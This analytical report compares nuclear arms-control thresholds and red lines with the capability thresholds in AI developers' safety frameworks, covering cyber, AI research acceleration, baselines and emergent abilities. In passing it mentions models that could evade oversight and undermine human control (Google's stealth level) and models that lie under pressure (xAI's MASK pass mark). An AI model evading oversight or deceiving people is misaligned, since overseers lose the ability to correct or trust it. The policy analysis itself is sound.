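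A new protocol in June 1990 provided for on-site measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and for inspection of those above 35 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine recount that the Senate gave its unanimous consent that September, after nearly a decade of debate. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after the leaders had agreed on the threshold.

### Kilograms and percentages

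The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

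These figures include an allowance for losses in manufacture, and they are also conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer needed far less and that the IAEA should cut its figures to about an eighth.

A quantity can also be easy to define but hard to measure. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller analyzed a plant that would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. The plant would handle so much plutonium that a measurement error of about 1 percent could hide a large theft. Miller calculated that inspectors could not reliably detect a yearly loss of less than about 246 kilograms, or some thirty significant quantities, from the plant's accounts. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals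 and frequent visits.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used limits that were easier to check. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235 and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. No physical change occurs at 3.67 percent, and by the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that has reached that level has already done roughly 60 percent of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. At 20 percent, the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, it has done about 90 percent.

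Inspectors could quickly detect small breaches of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice rose above the deal's figure of 130 tonnes, each time by less than a tonne. Iran shipped some abroad and the deal stayed in force. On 1 July 2019 inspectors found about 205 kilograms of enriched uranium, roughly 1 percent over the limit, and a week later they confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium beyond the deal's limit of 3.67 percent.

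This second breach was deliberate, and Iran had announced it. The United States had left the deal the year before and restored its sanctions, so governments that accepted the same measurements disagreed about who had broken the agreement. Although the limit was precise and everyone could see that Iran had crossed it, Britain, France and Germany did not bring back UN sanctions until September 2025. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent.

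### When a country becomes nuclear-armed

The most important threshold in nuclear politics is much vaguer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition is precise, but it leaves out every country that has acquired weapons since.

A first test is the traditional sign that a country has become a nuclear power, but it has been a poor guide in several cases. Israel has never openly tested, though most experts believe it has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before publicly disclosing the program. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and did not have weapons ready for use until years later. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and many experts thought it had partly failed.

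Some analysts proposed counting a country as nuclear-armed once it had one significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The political scientist Jacques Hymans objected in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010) that a stock of material, though easier to count, does not show that a country has the skill and organisation to make a working bomb. He thought a nuclear test remained the better sign, despite its faults. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (2013), by Hymans and Matthew Gratias, also argued against treating one significant quantity as the point at which Iran would have gone nuclear.

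From 1985, the Pressler Amendment made most American aid to Pakistan depend on this blurred line. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year until 1989, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme, while Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and the aid stopped. The president had strong reasons to want a particular answer when judging whether Pakistan had crossed the line, much as an AI developer does when it assesses its own model.

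### Syria and the ways around a red line

In August 2012, Barack Obama warned Syria that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a "red line". The warning sounded firm mainly because of that phrase. Obama did not specify how many weapons would cross the line, and he said only that crossing it would change his calculus, without promising any particular response.

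Small attacks followed, and they were hard to confirm. In April 2013 the White House reported that US intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. By June the agencies had high confidence and estimated 100 to 150 deaths. Obama responded by increasing support for the Syrian opposition. On 21 August an attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed far more people, 1,429 by the US government's count, and UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but did not identify who had used it. There was little doubt left that the line had been crossed, but the British parliament voted against joining a military strike, and Obama asked Congress for approval that he looked unlikely to get.

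Syria then agreed, under a deal between Russia and the United States, to give up its chemical weapons, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Obama's critics say his failure to strike taught other governments to ignore American warnings. His defenders reply that the threat removed more weapons than bombing would have. Inspectors later found that Syria's declaration had been incomplete, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

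The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how governments gain ground without crossing a rival's red line, notably in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018). He identifies four weaknesses that they exploit: a red line may be arbitrary, so that a slightly different one would have made as much sense; imprecise about what it forbids; incomplete, leaving open another route to the same goal; or unverifiable, so that the defender cannot prove a crossing. Altman's main example is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking anybody, which left the Western powers to fire first if they wanted to use force. The Western powers responded with an airlift, which Soviet forces could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft.

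Syria's early attacks exploited a line that was imprecise and hard to verify. The 150-kiloton limit was arbitrary and incomplete. In most modern nuclear weapons, a smaller "primary" explosion sets off the main one. As Evernden and Marsh describe, designers could keep testing primaries below the limit and still be reasonably confident that the complete weapon would work. Both countries went on developing new warheads without breaking the treaty.

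Netanyahu's line on the cartoon bomb had a similar gap. He drew it at the amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent that Iran would need as feedstock for one weapon. Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of its enriched uranium gas into oxide, while installing more centrifuges that would have let it enrich faster later.

### Whether small forces deter

An attack on a garrison was as sharp and visible as any threshold in deterrence, and much clearer than a sarin attack that nobody can confirm. Even so, there is considerable doubt about whether tripwire forces work.

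*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) argues that small tripwire forces mostly don't deter attacks. Leaders can avoid a war even after their soldiers have died. The United States withdrew its troops from Beirut after the 1983 bombing and from Somalia after the 1993 battle of Mogadishu. In autumn 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 people, and Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. An attacker may also think it can win before reinforcements arrive, and that the defender will then decide the territory isn't worth retaking.

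Reiter and Poast chose three historical cases in which the number of troops differed and documents record what the leaders were thinking. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea put the number at between 500 and 2,400, a force that American officials called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim persuaded him that it would be over in days.

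The third case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. Because German plans depended on crossing Belgium quickly, Reiter and Poast infer that a substantial British force would have deterred the attack, but a token one probably would not have. This is the weakest of the three cases because it concerns a deployment that never happened.

Korea is better evidence, though more than the troop numbers changed between 1949 and 1950. The Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast say only that the withdrawal helped make Stalin confident. The tripwire failed to prevent the attack even though the larger response did come, with the United States intervening within days.

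Their treatment of West Berlin, Schelling's own example, is more damaging to the theory. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev planned to invade the city, so there may have been no attack for the garrison to deter.

Other researchers have tested whether the public would demand a response. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward proposed that, after an attack on their troops, Americans might want to escalate to protect the country's reputation or to take revenge. They ran survey experiments in which people read about imaginary conflicts. Reiter and Poast summarise the effects as "contextually restricted, substantively limited, or non-existent". Musgrave and Ward's later paper, *The tripwire effect* (2023), used experiments that vary many features of a crisis at once and experiments built around short written scenarios.

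Surveys like these measure what people say about a hypothetical crisis, and a president might act differently in a real one. An earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz did find that people disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had already died. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 dissertation, argues against Reiter and Poast that nationalism lets even a small force tie its government's hands. The two sides disagree about what happens after an attack, but neither doubts that people would notice it.

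### Which conditions the old lines met

An if-then commitment needs a defined quantity, a sharp boundary, a crossing that people can see, and a response that follows. Older thresholds in deterrence and arms control varied widely in which of these conditions they met.

| Line | Defined quantity | Sharp boundary | Visible crossing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton test limit | Yes | By agreement | Within a margin of error | Consultation |
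| IAEA significant quantity | Yes | By convention | Poorly at large plants | Guides inspections |
| Iran's enrichment limits | Yes | By agreement | Yes, with inspectors present | Slow and disputed |
| Becoming nuclear-armed | No | No | Only if the country tests | Varied |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Partly | No | Only after a large attack | Disarmament deal, no strike |
| Attack on a tripwire force | Yes, an event | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

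None of the numerical limits marked a natural jump in danger. They were sharp because governments agreed on them, and agreement was enough partly because yield and enrichment are physical quantities. American and Soviet scientists could disagree about the size of an explosion, but they accepted that it had one, and better instruments could narrow the disagreement. The two countries also accepted from the start that small mistakes would happen, and they eventually agreed on a way to measure explosions on each other's territory.

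The two sides took longest to agree on how to measure the tests. For most of the treaty's first sixteen years, each side relied on its own measurements, and the Americans argued among themselves about a few tenths of a unit of magnitude. Evernden and Marsh found a burst of large American tests just before the limit took effect in March 1976, but from then on both countries kept to roughly 150 kilotons. This suggests that a threshold can influence behaviour before anyone can measure compliance well, provided both sides want to keep the agreement.

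How much error is tolerable depends on what happens when a limit is slightly exceeded. Negotiators could forgive a test of 160 kilotons because it gave the tester almost nothing. A limit on AI training compute, or on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), could include a similar allowance, since a developer can calculate both numbers from its records. An allowance is harder to set for dangerous capabilities because evaluators have no equivalent of a calibration explosion, in which a second method gives the true yield and shows how far off the usual method is.

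## How AI capability thresholds are worded

Companies write most AI capability thresholds as descriptions of what a model could do, or help a person do. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, used a number, which its negotiators could leave blank for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in. Whether a model crosses an AI threshold depends heavily on how words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "severe" are interpreted. The descriptions also differ between companies, so the same model could cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

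### Cyber operations

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and the work of exploiting them. (To harden a system is to make it difficult to break into, for instance by patching known flaws and shutting off services that nobody needs.)

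A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and build working attacks on them. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws "of all severity levels" and "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

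Google's only cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) is one sentence long. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

| Threshold | What the model does | Targets | Words that need judgement |
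|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations, or finds and exploits flaws | "Reasonably hardened" | "Reasonably", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits alone, or devises and runs new kinds of attack | "Hardened", and for exploits "many" critical systems | "Many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps attackers enough to add severe harm | Not stated | "Sufficient", "high impact", "severe" |
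| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No threshold | None | None |

"Many" is the hardest word to interpret in OpenAI's Critical definition. Suppose evaluators test a model on 40 well-protected systems and it breaks into 12. One evaluator may think 12 counts as "many", while another points to the 28 it failed to break into, and both might suspect that a different 40 would have produced a different score. "All severity levels" is awkward too. Read literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most serious flaws, which can't be what OpenAI meant.

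In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra was its first to reach Critical, and described the threshold in plainer words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, such a model can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step". That is looser than the framework's "without human intervention", since a person might still pick the targets or help the model when it gets stuck. The plainer version also leaves out the severity levels. A summary for general readers doesn't amend the framework, but a borderline model might meet the threshold under one wording and not the other.

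Evaluators can test a model against OpenAI's definition by choosing some hardened systems, letting the model attack them without human help and counting how many it breaks into. To apply Google's definition, they have to estimate how many people would use the model for attacks, how much more often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google's February 2025 framework instead set the threshold at help that cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning to a tenth or less. Researchers could test for that by comparing what teams spend with and without the model. The current wording is much harder to test, but it is closer to what Google cares about, because a tenfold saving might do little harm if lack of money isn't what stops attackers.

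Anthropic covers cyber attacks outside its scaling policy, in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it published to comply with California's law and that uses tiers to evaluate models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legal duties for frontier developers and named offensive cyber operations as one of four risks the duties should cover. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published alongside the model, lists cyber tests separately from the tests for the scaling policy. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to partners doing defensive work because of its cyber skills, although no threshold in the scaling policy required this. A company may therefore act even where its policy has no threshold, but outsiders cannot predict from the policy what it will do.

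### Research on AI itself

Companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research could leave less time to prepare for the other dangers. These thresholds contain more numbers than the cyber thresholds.

OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means that AI research is fully automated, and OpenAI gives two signs of this. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that models improve by a generation in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace.

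Four weeks implies that the step took about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Whether it did depends on which dates one uses:

| From | To | Time taken | One-fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | 14 weeks | Under 3 weeks |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | o3 released, 16 April 2025 | 19 weeks | Just under 4 weeks |
| o1 preview, 12 September 2024 | o3 released, 16 April 2025 | 31 weeks | About 6 weeks |

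The middle row fits OpenAI's figure, even though most of that period fell in 2025. A company that produced a new generation every five weeks would meet the threshold under the last row but not the other two. It would also have to decide what counts as a generation, and companies choose when to give a model a new name.

The lagging indicator also triggers late, because three months is long enough for three new generations at four weeks each. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards, so a company that waited for this indicator would stop only after building several models beyond the one that started the acceleration. The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its definition how good "superhuman" is.

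Anthropic sets its threshold for acceleration at double the usual rate. In its example, a developer's computing power triples in an ordinary year and better methods make that power three times as effective, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that has doubled its rate achieves an 81-fold scaleup in one year. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold pace would come to 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a whole year. These figures are only illustrative. In October 2024 Anthropic had estimated the historical rate at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold, but the current policy includes no such estimate.

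The pace of progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a good part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because that may not double the pace of progress.

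In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in research. For example, research might become so hard that progress would fall to half its usual rate without AI. Tools that restored the usual rate would double the pace compared with having no AI, but progress would be no faster than before. The earlier wording left this case open. Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

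Under the policy, the doubling can be one that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acceleration describes the pace of a company's research, so a company can cross this threshold before any of its models does. A forecast gives earlier warning than OpenAI's lagging indicator, but outsiders can't check it by rerunning a test.

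Google has two CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the first if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The February 2025 version suggested a doubling and named 2020–2024 as the comparison period, but the current version includes neither detail. A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities. "Any" could mean every team, or it could mean at least one, in which case automating a small team that does routine work would be enough.

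| | Automation | Acceleration | Cost of automated work | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | "Superhuman research-scientist agent" | Five times as fast, for several months | Not stated | 2024 |
| Google | "Any team" working on AI capabilities | "Substantially" faster | Roughly the same as people | "Historical rates" |
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers | Twice as fast | Up to five times as much | Progress without much AI help |
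| Karnofsky's 2024 proposal | Main capability teams at a top company | "Dramatic acceleration" | Similar | 2022–2024 |

A company whose rate of progress tripled would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google would have to decide whether a threefold increase counts as substantial.

### Baselines

Many misuse thresholds also measure a model's effect against a baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asks whether the model would let a well-funded team do what would require one of a few hundred leading specialists if the team had only 2023's AI models.

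Comparing models against a fixed year keeps the standard from loosening over time. If a company compared each model only with the one before, five models in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, taking it from 1 percent to 11 percent without any single increase looking large.

An old baseline gets harder to recreate over time. A proper control group for OpenAI's weapons threshold would now need the internet of 2021, without AI summaries in search results, and people who had learned nothing useful from a chatbot since then. In practice, evaluators have to estimate how such a group would have done.

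A framework can also use one baseline to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and another to decide how to respond. Google judges whether a model has reached a misuse CCL by comparing it with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers other publicly available models. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning makes it easier to justify releasing a model with a dangerous ability as that ability becomes more widely available.

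### Thresholds based on risk, outcomes and scores

A capability threshold leaves out how many people would misuse the capability. Suppose five people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. That adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If fifty people try, the same model adds one every year, so the risk is ten times higher even though the capability is identical.

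A risk threshold would also take attackers into account. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it limits risk directly, but they think nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

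To work, a risk threshold needs records of how often failures happen. In aviation, the threshold for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have long records of how often individual parts fail. AI developers have no comparable record of how often people try to cause a catastrophe with a model, or how often they succeed. Google's cyber CCL resembles a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no percentages or dollar amounts.

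Meta's February 2025 framework starts by listing catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. One cyber outcome is a fully automated break-in to a large company's network that is protected by best-practice security. Meta then considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) matches each of the framework's three risk levels to an action. Meta can release a model at the moderate level. The action is "do not release" at the high level, where a model gives significant uplift but cannot uniquely enable a catastrophe, and "stop development" at the critical level.

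Tying each level to an action makes the consequences easy to follow. The weak point is the word "uniquely". If a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's model strictly speaking doesn't enable it uniquely, so the second company to build a dangerous model might stay below a threshold that the first one crossed.

Magic, an American start-up that builds AI programmers, uses a test score as its threshold. Under its July 2024 policy, if a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming-contest problems, the company must add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model or developing it much further. Of the thresholds here, this one leaves the least room for argument. Some remains because the organisers of LiveCodeBench keep adding new problems, and a model's score depends on which months' problems the evaluators use.

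The score's connection with danger is much less clear than the score itself. Contest problems don't involve breaking into a network or growing a virus, and no particular danger begins at 50 percent. Magic's threshold made more sense as a cue to start looking for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can't solve such problems is unlikely to be a skilled hacker. But within six months, a score above 50 percent no longer marked a model as unusually advanced. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 65.9 percent for its R1 model and let anyone download the weights. This didn't set off Magic's trigger, which applied only to its own models. METR still listed Magic's policy among the twelve published frameworks in December 2025.

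xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used scores for something different. Its August 2025 framework allowed it to deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on models to contradict what they otherwise state to be true. These scores measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they can't tell xAI when a model has become capable enough to need stronger ones. The pass marks are a further problem. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would have met the standard for honesty.

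### Karnofsky's criteria and limit evals

Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire. It should come with a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm, and the harm should be very large. Safeguards against the harm should be difficult to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks credible. The description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test. And the capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

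To decide what counts as very large, he looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of causing more than $10 billion. He doesn't attach percentages to those phrases. If nontrivial meant 1 percent and substantial meant 10 percent, the expected loss at either threshold would be $1 billion. The figures rest on the principle that safeguards should prevent more damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. A safeguard that halved that risk would then be worth up to $500 million.

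Biological weapons easily meet this standard, since estimates of the economic losses from Covid-19 are in the trillions of dollars. Cyber attacks are a less clear case. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky thought AI could raise the annual damage from such attacks to tens of billions of dollars, but he considered the argument weaker than for some of the other risks and accepted that further analysis might overturn it. He also suggested that fraud might never do enough harm to qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents.

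OpenAI uses five criteria, partly based on Meta's framework, to choose the risks it tracks most closely. Like Karnofsky, it requires the threat to be plausible, severe and measurable. It adds that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for persuasion, AI that makes political campaigning far cheaper per vote, would be hard to justify under the last criterion because voters can change their minds and hold another election.

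Karnofsky quoted thresholds from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that evaluators could read them in many ways. This vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because they were well below the thresholds on almost any reading, but it would matter once models started to pass. In response, he proposed limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice.

For cyber operations, he suggested giving the model to people as skilled as the staff of a mid-level state hacking programme. They would try to break into organisations that had agreed to take part, using attacks as difficult as those the best intelligence agencies have carried out, and then report how they got in. For persuasion, experts would build a campaign around the model, test it on volunteers and compare its cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing.

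Karnofsky proposes running trials, with harmless substitutes, to see whether AI could lift a second-tier weapons programme to the level of the best. One of his precedents is a 1960s experiment in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb without access to any secrets. The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country could do the same. The physicists produced a credible design within about three years.

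Even if nobody runs a limit eval, describing it lets evaluators pick out a skill it requires and write a simpler test for that skill alone. A model that fails the simpler test would probably fail the full one. However, a limit eval does not provide a pass mark. One of Karnofsky's tripwires is AI that "dramatically" speeds up the discovery of software flaws. A trial with professional researchers could measure the speed-up precisely, but somebody would still have to decide how large a speed-up counts as dramatic. Karnofsky offered example figures for such terms and expected companies to adjust them to the risk they were willing to take.

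### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026 Google added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), below its CCLs. It had concluded that a model could pose significant risks before reaching a CCL, and it wanted to respond to those risks proportionately. There are two TCLs so far. One covers models that create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with "significant but not severe harm". The other covers models that are so good at avoiding oversight and understanding their own situation that Google "cannot rule out" that they could seriously undermine human control.

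The weapons TCL extended the framework to smaller attacks. The stealth TCL added less, because Google had used almost the same words in February 2025 for a CCL called "instrumental reasoning level 1". The company kept that threshold but gave it a lighter response.

The phrase "cannot rule out" makes this threshold depend on what Google knows as well as on what the model can do. A model might cross it because the available tests are poor, then drop back below it when someone develops better ones. The wording is sensible for a danger that is hard to detect, because it requires Google to act when it is unsure.

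Extra levels don't make the wording more precise. Google's evaluators used to decide whether a model could add severe harm from weapons, and now they must also decide whether it could add significant harm. Neither definition gives a number of deaths, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". But extra levels make each decision matter less, because evaluators who disagree about a borderline model may be arguing only over how strong its safeguards should be, rather than whether it needs special safeguards at all.

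Using several levels works only if they lead to different responses, which was not true of the "low" and "medium" levels that OpenAI dropped. At both of Google's weapons levels, the company develops safeguards, tests them and reviews the remaining risk before releasing the model publicly. The CCL adds an alert threshold, a recommended security level for the model's weights, and a safety case.

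## Whether AI abilities cross lines suddenly or gradually

Models may not change much at the threshold a company sets, however it is worded. A threshold can still be useful, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was, but it matters whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly or gradually. Evaluators can easily agree that a model has an ability that appears all at once, but they may get no warning. A gradual increase gives them plenty of warning but leaves more room to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

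### The emergence debate

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and then the scores rose sharply. This pattern was worrying for if-then commitments because a developer might train a somewhat larger model and find a dangerous ability that no earlier model had shown signs of.

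In reply, the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An arithmetic answer usually counted as right only if every digit was right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its accuracy on whole five-digit answers rises from 3 to 59 percent, with most of the gain near the end. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. The Stanford researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough rule.

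Wei replied that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. The two positions are fairly compatible. Partial credit helps forecasters see an ability coming, while the all-or-nothing score is closer to measuring the danger, because a virus must be fully assembled to infect anyone.

Scoring rules may not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until they could predict text well enough, and then improved. This happened even under smooth scoring rules. Models of different sizes that predicted text equally well also got similar scores.

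### Twenty steps in a row

Many dangerous projects have a long series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model completes each with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, the model completes the whole task with probability *p*²⁰. The table compares this probability with those for shorter and longer tasks.

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
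|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 81 percent adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of finishing the 20-step task, while raising it from 97 to 98 percent adds 12 points. Skill can therefore improve steadily while the practical danger stays negligible for a long time and then climbs steeply.

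Fast but gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump if tests are infrequent. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it fails 20 percent of steps at first but halves that rate every six months. Its chance of finishing the task, measured every six months, would be 1, 12, 36, 60 and 78 percent. Evaluators who tested it once a year would see only 1, 36 and 78 percent and might report a sudden jump, even though the model improved steadily between tests.

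Where the steep part falls depends on the task. If a company set its threshold at a 50 percent chance of success, a model would cross it with a per-step success rate of 87 percent on the 5-step task, about 97 percent on the 20-step task and just over 99 percent on the 100-step task. The same model could be well past the threshold for a simple scam and far below it for a long break-in. A company that announces one threshold for "cyber operations" therefore has to choose which operations it means, whether or not it states that choice publicly.

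In real tasks, a model may be able to correct a mistake or start again. If it notices its mistakes and gets one more try at each step, a 90 percent per-step success rate becomes 99 percent, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 12 to 82 percent. A developer might achieve that without further training by giving the model a better way to check its work. An attacker can also restart the whole task. Ten attempts with a 12 percent chance each give about a 73 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are realistic for breaking into computers, but less so for growing a pathogen, where each attempt may take months.

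Danger can also appear suddenly when one step of a task is much harder than the rest. A model that succeeds at each of 19 steps 99 percent of the time, but always fails the twentieth, never finishes the task. If its successor manages that last step 90 percent of the time, the chance of finishing goes from zero to 74 percent. Evaluators who know which step is holding a model back can watch that step closely.

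### Steady scores and sudden usefulness

At the end of 2025, programmers experienced what felt like a sudden jump in AI abilities. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes widely about AI, felt in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved only incrementally, but enough to tip across "an invisible capability line", so that the models could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems.

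The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose in small steps over the same period. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, the best score was 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November, 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex the following February. The uncertainty in each score was about as large as the steps between them. Yann Dubois, who works on training at OpenAI, told Matt Turck in an interview (edited version titled *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that the change felt sudden partly because models had become more reliable, making fewer errors at each step until the tools started to feel useful in practice.

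An average over many tests can rise steadily while models gain individual skills abruptly, one after another, so the smooth index does not prove that every ability grew smoothly.

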